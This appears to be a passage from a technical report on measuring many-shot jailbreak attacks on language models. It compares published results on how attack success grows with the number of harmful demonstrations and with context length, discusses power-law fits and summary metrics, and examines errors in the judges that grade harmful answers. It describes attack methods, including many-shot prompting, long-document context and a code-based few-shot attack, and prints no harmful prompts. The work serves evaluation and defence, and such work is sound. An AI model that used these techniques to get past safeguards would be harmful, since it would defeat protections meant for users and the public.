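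The results in the neutral column still don't resemble those for Claude 2.0, which gave harmful answers to 39% to 73% of requests at 205 shots. Differences in training are one plausible reason. Meta reported using supervised fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 more resistant to many-shot attacks, and Kim and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter base model, which had not been trained as an assistant. In that model, harmful demonstrations raised attack success and harmless ones had little effect, which is largely consistent with the 2024 account. The finished assistant was more resistant to harmful demonstrations than the base model but more vulnerable to harmless ones.

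The model can't be the whole explanation, though, because two teams got very different results from the same one. In the role-play tests with medium-length demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answers at any shot count from 4 to 512. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reported attack success that peaked at 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B without any defence. That test took its target requests from HarmBench, used different demonstrations and judged responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap of more than 60 points.

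In the same 2026 tests, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were more resistant, but attack success on them also rose as shots were added, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% at 256. The exact shape of the curves is uncertain because the paper's text puts the Llama peak at 64 shots, while its main table gives the same figure for 32. The tests did not control for prompt length, and none of the four models belongs to the generation on sale at the end of 2026.

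*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* also examines internal representations in two of the models. As the number of harmful demonstrations increased from 1 to 16, the representation of one fixed harmful request moved step by step from the region where harmful prompts normally lie towards the region for harmless ones. The paper interprets this as a temporary form of learning, comparable to fine-tuning the model on the same examples. However, the prompts also grew longer at every step. Repeating the measurement with harmless exchanges would show how much of the movement comes from the content of the demonstrations.

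The source of the demonstrations may also matter. Safety training may have included some of the public datasets that Kim and colleagues drew on, which would make their demonstrations less effective than the newly written ones from 2024. Running both kinds of demonstration on the same model would test this with little effort, but neither team did so.

Part of the disagreement comes from the metric. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the 2024 power law on Llama-3.1-8B, using the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers. Kim and colleagues found that, on the same model, negative log-likelihood fell steadily while attack success stayed near zero at most shot counts. The two findings are compatible because a harmful answer can become a thousand times more likely and still be too rare to appear in a test of 50 requests.

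Kim and colleagues add that negative log-likelihood tends to fall in longer contexts anyway, so a drop doesn't prove that refusals are weakening. But the metric can't explain the result for Claude 2.0, because the rise also appeared in the answers the model wrote.

For that model, the topic tests by Anil and colleagues are good evidence that the demonstrations themselves mattered. Narrow demonstrations failed and varied ones succeeded at the same shot counts and presumably similar lengths, so a long prompt was not sufficient by itself.

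### Long documents without demonstrations

Another way to measure the effect of length is to use long documents instead of invented dialogues. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models 1,543 risky instructions, both alone and with a related web document or set of documents averaging 5,424 words. Every model gave fewer safe responses with the documents. The rate of safe responses fell from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, and from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

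The scoring rule exaggerates these drops. Lu and colleagues ran each long case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. The short version needed just one safe response. Suppose the document had no effect, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an unsafe response 10.1% of the time in each position. If the two sets of failures never overlapped, the combined score would be 79.8%, close to the 77.7% the team measured. The same worst-case calculation gives 48.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, so most of its fall to 13.4% must have another cause.

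To find that cause, the team paired each of 400 instructions with three contexts of equal length: random words, a document on an unrelated safety topic, and the original relevant document. All four models in this experiment were least safe with the relevant document. The type of context made a clear difference for the GPT-4o models but relatively little for the Llama-3.1 models.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues varied the length of the context. They split 200 long documents into 100-word paragraphs, ranked them by relevance, and built shorter contexts from the most relevant ones. Safety in the Llama-3.1 models kept falling as the context grew. In the GPT-4o models it dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then barely changed. Someone evaluating many-shot attacks could easily mistake the GPT-4o drop for an effect of length, when a short relevant passage produces nearly all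 of it. The benchmark leaves out many-shot attacks, so these results concern ordinary tasks such as summarising and rewriting.

A different paper also called *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found almost no effect of length, but its design could easily have hidden one. It introduced LongSafetyBench, a set of about 1,000 multiple-choice questions averaging 41,900 tokens. Questions usually offer four responses, one of which recognises the danger and handles it safely. One of the ten tasks uses a long series of harmful dialogues, but the overall score combines its results with those of the other nine.

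Before any extra safety training, Llama-3.1-8B chose the safe response 43.2% of the time with a 32,000-token limit, 48.8% with 64,000 and 49.3% with 128,000. Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.4%, 49.8% and 49.6% at the same limits. These limits are maximums, not the actual lengths of the prompts. At 32,000 tokens, Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any question that was too long. If they applied the same rule at the higher limits, many questions would have been identical at 64,000 and 128,000, so one would expect stable scores. Choosing a safe option from a list also doesn't show what the model would write if asked directly.

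*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* comes closer to the control that the role-play experiments lacked. It used harmless books as filler, with no invented dialogue or jailbreak instruction, and tested 15 models on prompts without filler and on prompts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. In one condition, a harmful request from AdvBench appeared word for word at a random place in the text. In the others, the model had to combine two to four fragments to infer the same request. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question.

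This design holds length fixed while varying how much the model has to infer. When the request was explicit, the average share of safe responses was 100% without filler, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. When the model had to infer the request, the figures were 55%, 43% and 42%. Having to infer the request therefore lowered the share by 45 points before any filler was added, far more than length did in either condition. Most of the decline from length occurred by 16,000 tokens, so a test that compared only 16,000 with 64,000 would have shown a drop of about one point.

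Gemini 3 Flash was the one large exception to the averages. With explicit requests, it fell from 100% to 72% and then 55%, while GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% throughout. So length can weaken refusals in some models even without demonstrations. However, the study stopped at 64,000 tokens, and the late jump in Llama-3.1-70B came somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000. The study also hid the request inside a book, whereas a many-shot prompt puts it at the end, where the model is unlikely to miss it.

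A check with harmless fragments suggests that losing track of the material is not why models give unsafe answers to long prompts. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b correctly combined 95% to 100% of the harmless sets, but only 40% to 53% of its responses to the harmful sets were safe.

Longer prompts reduced GPT-oss-120b's safety much less when it reasoned more before answering. At a low reasoning setting, it gave safe responses to 72% of the inferred requests without filler and only 12% at 64,000 tokens. At a high setting, the figures were 92% and 63%, so the loss from length shrank from 60 points to 29. An evaluator measuring the effect of length in a reasoning model has to keep this setting the same for every prompt, and should probably run the comparison at more than one setting.

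## Summarising how attack success changes with shot count

A many-shot test produces a success rate for each shot count, but people who compare models usually want one or two numbers. Evaluators can fit a formula to the results and report its parameters, or report a single figure, such as the success rate at 128 shots. Either way, they discard some information, and two reasonable summaries of the same results can lead to different conclusions about which model is safer.

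### The 2024 power law

Anil and colleagues fitted a formula to the negative log-likelihood of prewritten harmful answers, not to the attack success rate. With natural logarithms, a probability of 37% gives a value of 1, 1% gives 4.6, and one in a billion gives 20.7, so a high value means strong resistance. The average over many target requests followed this formula, where *n* is the number of demonstrations:

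mean negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

With one demonstration, n^(−α) equals 1, so the value is C + K. The exponent α sets how fast the value falls as *n* grows, and K is the floor it approaches.

If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log(value) = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The line's height at one shot is log C, and α is how steeply it slopes down. A positive K makes the line flatten out. On the personality test, the curves for all five models in the 2024 study had a straight stretch once the prompt held enough shots. For Claude 2.0, the slopes were also similar across the four categories of harmful request.

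The slope is easier to read as a percentage. Each doubling of the shot count multiplies the value by 2^(−α), so the value falls by about 29% per doubling when α is 0.5 and by about 16% when α is 0.25. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026), a paper unrelated to safety, reports its power laws this way. It also reports the goodness of fit and tests whether the slope differs from zero, both of which would suit a many-shot evaluation.

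The formula has no finite value at zero shots, because n^(−α) grows without limit as *n* approaches zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried a bounded power law, which replaces *n* with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is an extra fitted parameter. This version levels off at both ends and fit the results on the psychopathy questions well, even at low shot counts. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that it may fit better only because of the extra parameter.

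### What the intercept and slope mean for safety

Suppose a model has C = 20, α = 0.5 and K = 0. Its negative log-likelihood is 20 divided by the square root of the shot count, so it falls to 1 at 400 shots. The table compares this model with one that has twice the intercept parameter C and one that has half the exponent α. All the numbers are invented.

| Shots | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 40, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.25 |
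|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 16 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 160,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |

When K is zero, the number of shots needed to reach a given value is (C ÷ value)^(1/α). Doubling C multiplies that count by the same factor for any chosen value. The factor here is four, so the count for a value of 1 rises from 400 shots to 1,600. Halving α squares the count, raising it from 400 to 160,000.

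At 200 tokens per demonstration, the three counts give prompts of 80,000, 320,000 and 32 million tokens. A million-token context window fits the second prompt but not the third, so in this example halving α would protect a model with that window, but doubling C would not.

The model with the doubled C is more resistant below 16 shots, the two models are equal at 16, and the model with the smaller exponent is more resistant above 16. An evaluator who tested only up to 16 shots would therefore wrongly conclude that doubling C gives better resistance to long prompts.

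For this reason, Anil and colleagues treat a higher intercept as a delay, and look for defences that bring the slope close to zero or raise K. In their tests, further safety training mostly raised the intercept. They concede that a long enough delay can be adequate for a model with a limited context window. But they also found that combining demonstrations with another jailbreak could lower the intercept, which would shorten the delay.

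### How the fit varied with model size

Anil and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each of five model sizes in the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. The team saw the same tendency in many ordinary tasks, where learning quickly from examples is useful. If models use the same ability to learn harmful and harmless patterns, improving in-context learning could also make them easier to attack.

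Another fit in the same paper complicates this result. It used a single formula to cover both shot count and model size for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. In that formula, every model has the same exponent, and size changes only the final constant, equivalent to K. The formula fitted two standard benchmarks well, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, but it failed on the psychopathy questions.

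The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A curve with a high floor flattens early, so a straight line fitted to it is less steep. If larger models have lower floors, their fitted lines will be steeper even when the underlying exponent is the same. An evaluator who compares slopes between models should therefore say whether the fit included the floor term K. The finding about size also comes from models long out of date, so it is safer to measure a new model's slope than to infer it from the model's size.

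### Strengths and limits of log-likelihood

Log-likelihood's main advantage is that it registers change while successful attacks are still too rare to show up in samples. If adding 32 demonstrations raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, an evaluator who samples 500 answers before and after will probably see no harmful ones either time. But the negative log-likelihood falls from 20.7 to 9.2, which shows that resistance is weakening.

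Its main limit is that it scores one particular answer, while a model can comply in many other ways. For the 2024 harmful requests, Claude 2.0's average value was roughly 400 to 560 on prompts of 1 to 64 shots. A value of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174), so the model would never produce that exact text. Yet at 64 shots, between 14% and 37% of its sampled answers were harmful. Converting the fitted curve into a success rate therefore requires an assumption about the other harmful answers.

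The negative log-likelihood also depends on the answer's length, because it is a sum over all the answer's tokens. In the 2024 study, full-length answers scored in the hundreds, while yes-or-no answers scored below 10. Dividing by the number of tokens puts the scores on a similar scale, but most of a long answer's score still comes from its wording.

To see why wording matters, suppose that beginning to comply accounts for 10 points of an answer's score and the exact wording accounts for another 440. If demonstrations cut the first part from 10 to 1, the total falls by only 2%, from 450 to 441, even though the probability that the model begins to comply rises from about one in 22,000 to 37%. The score can also improve for the attacker without the model becoming more willing to comply, because demonstrations can teach it the style of the prewritten answers. This may partly explain why Kim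 and colleagues saw log-likelihood improve steadily for the attacker on Llama-3.1-8B while the success rate stayed near zero.

Averaging log-probabilities across requests can rank models differently from averaging probabilities, because a few requests that a model almost never answers can outweigh many that it often answers. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer with 10% probability on every request, while a second does so with 50% probability on half the requests and one-in-a-million probability on the rest. The second model looks much more resistant by mean negative log-likelihood (7.3, compared with 2.3 for the first), but it would give harmful answers 25% of the time, compared with 10% for the first.

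Training can also shift a model's effective temperature, which controls how strongly it favours its most likely answers. If a model has only two possible answers and gives the harmful one a 1% probability, halving the temperature cuts that to about 0.01%. The negative log-likelihood doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the ranking of the two answers stays the same. Anil and colleagues checked whether this could explain the higher intercepts they saw after reinforcement learning. Changing Claude 2.0's temperature between 0.7 and 1.9 moved the intercept on the insult test, but by much less than training had.

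Finally, measuring log-likelihood requires the probabilities that the model assigns to text the evaluator has written, and many providers do not return these. The measure is therefore most useful for open-weight models and for developers testing their own systems. Evaluators comparing closed models usually have only sampled answers.

### Four summaries that need only sampled answers

The simplest summary is the success rate at a fixed shot count. Evaluators can also report the maximum success rate across all tested shot counts, the average success rate over the logarithm of the shot count, or the smallest shot count at which the success rate reaches a set threshold. The table below gives success curves for two invented models, Early and Late, named for whether attacks begin to work at low or high shot counts.

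| Shots | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 8% | 0% |
| 8 | 18% | 0% |
| 16 | 26% | 0% |
| 32 | 30% | 1% |
| 64 | 30% | 4% |
| 128 | 30% | 15% |
| 256 | 30% | 45% |
| 512 | 30% | 80% |

The choice of summary decides which of them looks less safe:

| Summary | Early | Late | Less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 64 shots | 30% | 4% | Early |
| Success at 256 shots | 30% | 45% | Late |
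| Maximum over the grid | 30% | 80% | Late |
| Average over log shot count | 20.4% | 14.5% | Early |
| Smallest count reaching 10% | 8 | 128 | Early |
| Smallest count reaching 50% | Above 512 | 512 | Late |

A fixed shot count is easy to understand and repeat, but the ranking can change with the count. In the 2024 study, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to slightly more deception than discrimination requests at 64 shots, far fewer at 128, and slightly more again at 205. The small gaps at 64 and 205 could be noise, but the 13-point gap at 128 probably isn't. An evaluator should choose the count before seeing the results, ideally to match the prompt lengths the deployed product allows.

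The maximum success rate across shot counts suits an evaluation where the attacker can pick the most effective count. It also captures the peak of a curve that rises, falls and rises again, which a fixed count can miss. However, it tends to overstate success because it favours results that are high by chance. If a model's true rate were 10% at all ten shot counts, and each measurement used 50 requests with independent errors, the highest result would average about 17%. Retesting the highest-scoring shot count with new demonstrations and freshly sampled answers removes most of this bias.

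The average over log shot count gives each doubling equal weight, so on this grid it is the mean of the ten rates. It uses all the data and is less noisy than a single point, but it depends on where the grid ends. If the test continued to 1,024 and 2,048 shots, and Early stayed at 30% while Late reached 90% and then 95%, the averages would be 22% for Early and 27.5% for Late, reversing their ranking. Two averages are comparable only if they cover the same range. Zero has no logarithm, so the evaluator should report the zero-shot rate separately.

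The smallest shot count that reaches a chosen success rate shows how long an attack has to be, which is useful for setting a limit on prompt length. This count depends heavily on the chosen rate, as the last two rows of the table show. Its precision is also limited by the shot counts tested. If the curve first reaches the rate at 128 shots and the previous count tested was 64, the true threshold is probably between the two. If the curve later falls below the rate again, the evaluator should report it.

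If attack success never reaches the set rate, the threshold is above the largest shot count tested, here 512. Recording it as 512 would understate the model's resistance, and leaving it out would discard the most resistant cases. Statisticians call such a result censored, because the true value lies beyond the range measured. A median can often still summarise a set of thresholds that includes censored results. For example, the median of 32, 64 and "above 512" is 64, whatever the third value is.

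### Best case, typical case and combined coverage

Attackers choose the settings that work best, which is a serious reason to report only the maximum success rate. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) accept that the best case matters but argue that it omits how typical that result is and how many requests are vulnerable across all settings. They measure the first as the gap between the best and mean success rates, divided by the best. They measure the second as union coverage, the share of requests for which the attack succeeds in at least one tested setting.

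One attack teaches a model a code through a few examples and then makes the harmful request in that code. On Mistral-7B, with everything else held at its most effective setting, success ranged from 49% to 81% across six example counts between 1 and 10, and 95% of the requests succeeded with at least one of those counts. Across all 36 settings, the highest success rate was 81% and the mean was 16%, but every request succeeded under at least one setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting reached only 17%, but 43% of requests succeeded under at least one setting.

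These figures show that different settings can succeed on different requests, which can't be seen from the maximum success rate alone. But each additional setting gives the attacker another attempt, so repeating the best setting would probably have produced some of the extra coverage. The measure of how typical the best result is also depends on which settings are tested. Adding many settings that barely work lowers the mean and makes the best result look more exceptional, without changing what an attacker can do.

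The measure is 0.32 for the invented Early curve and 0.82 for the invented Late curve. Late's 80% maximum is therefore far from typical of the tested range, but someone deploying a model that accepts 512-shot prompts would still have to plan for it.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also gives reason not to rely on a single figure. Changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom, and changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

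### Why a good fit does not justify extrapolation

Evaluators could save a lot of money by fitting a formula to results from short prompts and using it to predict results for long ones, but several formulas can fit the tested range almost equally well and then diverge beyond it. Suppose an evaluator tests up to 32 shots and finds values that match C = 20, α = 0.5 and K = 0. A formula with C = 19.1, α = 0.56 and K = 1 stays within about 0.2 of the first over that range. At 400 shots, the first formula gives a value of 1, while the second gives 1.67 and stays above 1 however long the prompt.

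Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) measured this problem directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They compared four formulas: the power law, its bounded version, an S-shaped logistic curve, and a new formula that treats the model as updating its estimate of which task it is doing. They trained small models on artificial data and fitted each formula twice, first to all the points and then to only the first 5%, using the second fit to predict the rest. The table shows the typical error as a share of the average measured probability.

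| Formula | Error when fitted to all points | Error when predicting the last 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% |

All four formulas fit the data about equally well, but the worst prediction has more than twice the error of the best. The formula that predicted most accurately had the largest fitting error, though only by a tiny margin. A close fit within the tested range is therefore poor evidence that a formula will predict attack success for longer prompts.

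Arora and colleagues then fitted the formulas to seven real models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using both ordinary tasks and harmful requests. The average errors were much larger, at 16% to 17%, and most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. The researchers also left out the last 10% of each context window because many models perform worse there. A safety evaluation needs those results, although omitting them is sensible for a study of learning. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B became vulnerable only at about 128,000 tokens, so a smooth formula fitted to its results on shorter prompts would probably have missed the change.

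Formulas for probabilities can do better on narrow tasks. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, repeated the 2024 personality test on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 shots. The probability that the model displayed the trait followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. They also varied the model's internal activity directly, which moved the curve towards lower or higher shot counts. Their formula's predictions of the shot count at which the trait became more likely than not had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured values. But the test used yes-or-no questions on which the model's behaviour changed completely within the tested range, and full-length harmful answers may not follow such a regular curve.

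An evaluator should test a formula's predictions on results that were not used to fit it. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) did this with an S-shaped formula that predicts sampled success rates from factors such as the number and share of harmful demonstrations. For attacks using images, the formula's predictions on the held-out measurements were off by about 3.5 percentage points on average. To test a forecast about longer prompts, the evaluator has to hold out the longest ones, because a random selection mostly tests how well the formula fills gaps between known points.

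Even a stable-looking slope may result from averaging over many requests and not describe any one of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that, when each request was attempted repeatedly, the average across requests followed a power law that no individual request followed. Biroli (2026) reports in *Escaping Alignment* that, for the same kind of attack, the fitted exponent changes as the number of attempts grows. Neither study varied shot count, but similar averaging could affect a many-shot curve.

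### Publish the whole curve

Because no single summary is right for every reader, evaluators should publish the success rate at every shot count they tested. For each shot count, they should also report the number of requests, the number of successes and the typical prompt length in tokens, all broken down by type of harm. Readers can then calculate any of the four summaries themselves, or compare two models over the range of shot counts that both tests covered.

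A table of rates is still not enough to calculate union coverage, because it doesn't show whether the attack succeeded on the same requests at each shot count. The evaluator has to release the outcome for each request, but can identify requests by number instead of publishing their harmful text. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal point out that this takes little extra work once the model's answers have been collected.

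A headline number is still useful if the evaluator chooses it in advance and reports it beside the curve. "Success reached 10% at 128 shots and 80% at 512, the largest count tested" describes Late better than either figure alone. The evaluator can also report a fitted intercept and slope next to it, along with the range of shot counts used in the fit and whether K was free to vary. On a graph, the fitted line should stop at the last measured point or continue as a dashed line labelled as a forecast in the caption.

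## Deciding which answers count as harmful

Each point on a success curve is the share of answers that a judge labeled harmful, so two teams that define harm differently can draw different curves from the same answers. Evaluators have used the term "attack success" for at least four outcomes, and a long prompt can cause some of them without the others.

### Four outcomes

A non-refusal is any answer that doesn't decline the request. Compliance means the model attempts the task, however badly. A policy violation is an answer that breaks a written rule, such as a ban on abusive messages. Practical help is content that would make it easier to cause harm.

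| What the model writes | Non-refusal | Compliance | Policy violation | Practical help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A polite refusal | No | No | No | No |
| Text that drifts off the subject | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agreement, then empty generalities | Yes | Yes | Depends on the rule | No |
| An abusive message, written on request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Confident instructions that don't work | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
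| Accurate, specific instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some answers don't fit any row. For example, an answer can look like a refusal but still give practical help, as when a model apologises, says it can't help, and then gives the instructions anyway.

The 2024 study counted different outcomes as successful attacks on different tasks. The yes-or-no answers on its personality test couldn't help anyone do harm, so the attack success rates close to 100% on that test don't measure the same thing as Claude 2.0's 73% for deception.

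Evaluators can also mistake compliance for a policy violation. One large jailbreak study reported success above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests, which it described as prohibited by OpenAI. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that answering only one of them would clearly violate it. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

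Setting a written success criterion before the test makes such mistakes easier to find. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the judge as an imperfect substitute for that criterion, which might be an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks the policy. They add that a precise criterion can still be useless. Counting every answer that contains the word "hibiscus" as a success, for example, would leave no room for disagreement but would have nothing to do with safety.

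### When a model stops refusing and answers badly

Long prompts can make a model less competent as well as less likely to refuse. If both happen, the non-refusal rate rises while the rate of harmful answers stays level or falls.

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, measured non-refusal and success rates on 80 requests from HarmBench, with harmless text as the filler. They counted an answer as a non-refusal if it didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase, and as a success if HarmBench's classifier found that it fulfilled the harmful request. As the prompts grew longer, Mistral-7B refused less often, but its success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%. The team attributes this drop to the model becoming worse at carrying out tasks it no longer refused.

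A fall of 3.5 points is only about three requests out of 80, so it could be chance. But an evaluator who counted only refusals would have reported that the attack grew stronger with length. Similarly, when the team moved the harmful request around within the prompt for Qwen2.5-7B, the arrangement with the fewest refusals also had the lowest rate of harmful answers, apparently because the model often overlooked the request.

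Shah and colleagues also ran a many-shot attack for comparison, which succeeded on 12.5% of requests against Mistral-7B, far below the 58% with no added text. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the demonstrations made the model refuse more or answer worse. The difference matters to developers because protection that comes from poor answers will probably disappear once the model handles long prompts better.

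The same doubt applies to Kim and colleagues' 95% success rate for Llama-3.1-70B with meaningless text, since their judge mainly checked whether the model accepted the request. The result is good evidence that the model stopped refusing, but much weaker evidence that its answers were useful. Regrading the saved answers for content would show whether they were, without running the model again.

### Refusal classifiers

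The simplest judge is a program that searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". If it finds one, it records a refusal; otherwise, it records a successful attack. This takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, so early jailbreak studies often relied on it.

Searching answers for common refusal phrases produces errors in both directions. This method counts a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack, and does the same with an answer that repeats part of the prompt or breaks off after a few words. It counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. Many-shot prompts probably make these errors more common, because a model that copies the style of the demonstrations may no longer refuse in its usual words.

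A trained classifier can recognise refusals that a phrase list would miss, but it can still fail on answers unlike those in its training data. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one team whose classifier labelled answers as harmful when they contained only an unknown-word or end-of-text marker. The team fixed this by filtering out these answers. Evaluators can find such errors by reading a few dozen answers at the highest shot count before calculating any rates.

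A non-refusal rate is still worth reporting if it is labeled accurately. It shows how the demonstrations affect whether the model answers, separately from the quality of the answer. The same classifier can also measure over-refusal on harmless requests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) combines over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests in a single index.

### Judges that grade the content

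By 2024, researchers had begun to replace refusal checks with judges that grade the content of answers. HarmBench, released that year, came with a version of Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to detect answers that were clear and more than minimal examples of the harmful behaviour. For copyrighted text, HarmBench used a separate program that compared the answer with the original work.

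StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) scores answers with a rubric. A language model records whether the answer is a refusal, then grades how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. For any other answer, the evaluator converts both grades to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, so grades of 2 and 4 become 0.25 and 0.75 and give a score of 0.5. The team designed StrongREJECT for what they called empty jailbreaks, which get a model to answer but produce nothing of value. They found that earlier methods had often overstated how well attacks worked.

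The same average rubric score can correspond to different attack success rates. A mean of 0.3 could come from 30 fully harmful answers in 100, or from 60 that each score 0.5. To compare rubric scores with success rates from other studies, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off in advance and publish the share of answers above it. Rubrics also give higher scores to more convincing answers, which may still be wrong.

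Some judges check only for policy violations. In its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons gives the judge the original request along with the answer and has it label the answer violating or non-violating. Including the request makes the label more accurate, since a short answer may mean little without it.

In a many-shot test, the judge should see the target request and the answer but not the demonstrations. A judge that is itself a language model could learn from hundreds of examples of compliance, just as the model under test can, and might then grade differently at 256 shots than at zero. Leaving out the demonstrations also shortens the judge's input, which lowers the cost of grading. If an answer makes sense only with something earlier in the prompt, a human should read it.

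Using one judge for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Chouldechova and colleagues collect several examples from other studies:

- Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe way of responding that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook for a harmful answer. They rarely made this mistake with other models.
- Measured success fell as models wrote longer answers, plausibly because the judge's error rate changed with length.
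- Language models tend to favour text that they wrote themselves, so a judge may treat its own provider's models differently.
- Some confused answers, in which the model invents content unrelated to the request, led commonly used judges to report a success. Attacks that work by confusing the model may therefore look more effective than they are.

Each of these errors can change a ranking. An evaluator should give every model the same limit on answer length, avoid relying on a single judge from one of the providers under test, and report how often the judge was wrong for each model. Judge models sometimes decline to grade harmful text. Those cases need their own label, because treating them as harmless would leave some of the worst answers out of the measured rate of harmful answers.

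### When the judge has to be an expert

Non-experts can tell whether a model wrote an insult or a threatening letter, but they usually can't tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. A language model can get this wrong too. Expert review is therefore the best available way to judge whether an answer to a technical request gives practical help, though experts can disagree, as the two who vetted requests for Timm and colleagues did.

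Expert time is expensive, so evaluators mostly use experts to check an automatic judge. Two experts grade the same sample of answers without seeing which model wrote them, how many demonstrations the prompt contained or what the judge decided. Their rate of agreement is worth publishing. If they agree on only 85% of the answers, an evaluator who claims the judge is 95% accurate needs to explain how the disagreements were settled.

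### How judge errors change the measured rate

Let *a* be the true share of harmful answers. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags TPR·a of all answers correctly and FPR·(1 − a) by mistake, so on average:

measured rate = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, both systems give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. Only one pair of values for the judge's error rates fits each result, and the table applies these values to 1,000 answers from each system.

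| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Harmful answers caught, out of 500 | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged, out of 500 | 80 | 150 |
| Answers labelled correctly, out of 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Measured rate of harmful answers | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, which misses more of System A's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of System B's harmless ones. A larger sample would not remove the gap, because the formula describes the average result. It would only make the wrong figures more precise. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either, since it is the same for both systems.

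Overall accuracy is even less informative when harmful answers are rare. If 5% of the answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer harmless is 95% accurate but detects none of the harmful ones. Evaluators therefore need to report the true positive rate and the false positive rate separately.

Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50 for System B. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

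The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If System A's true FPR were 20% instead of 16%, the estimate would fall from 50% to 46%. Dividing by TPR − FPR also magnifies random error, here by a factor of 1.67. If the judge is barely better than guessing, the divisor is close to zero and the corrected rate is almost meaningless.

If a judge's error rates stay constant along a success curve, they change the curve's height but keep its general shape. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a true rise from 1% to 60% is measured as a rise from about 6% to 56%. Summaries that use a threshold can still be badly wrong. If the FPR were 10%, the measured curve would already be at the 10% mark at zero shots, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

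### False positives when harmful answers are rare

When only 1% of answers are harmful, most of the answers a judge flags may be harmless. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful, and a judge with a TPR of 90% flags 90 of them. If its FPR is 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless answers. The evaluator then reports a rate of 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged answers are harmless.

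The table gives the measured rate for judges that all catch 90% of harmful answers but have different false positive rates.

| True rate | FPR of 5% | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 54.4% | 54.0% |

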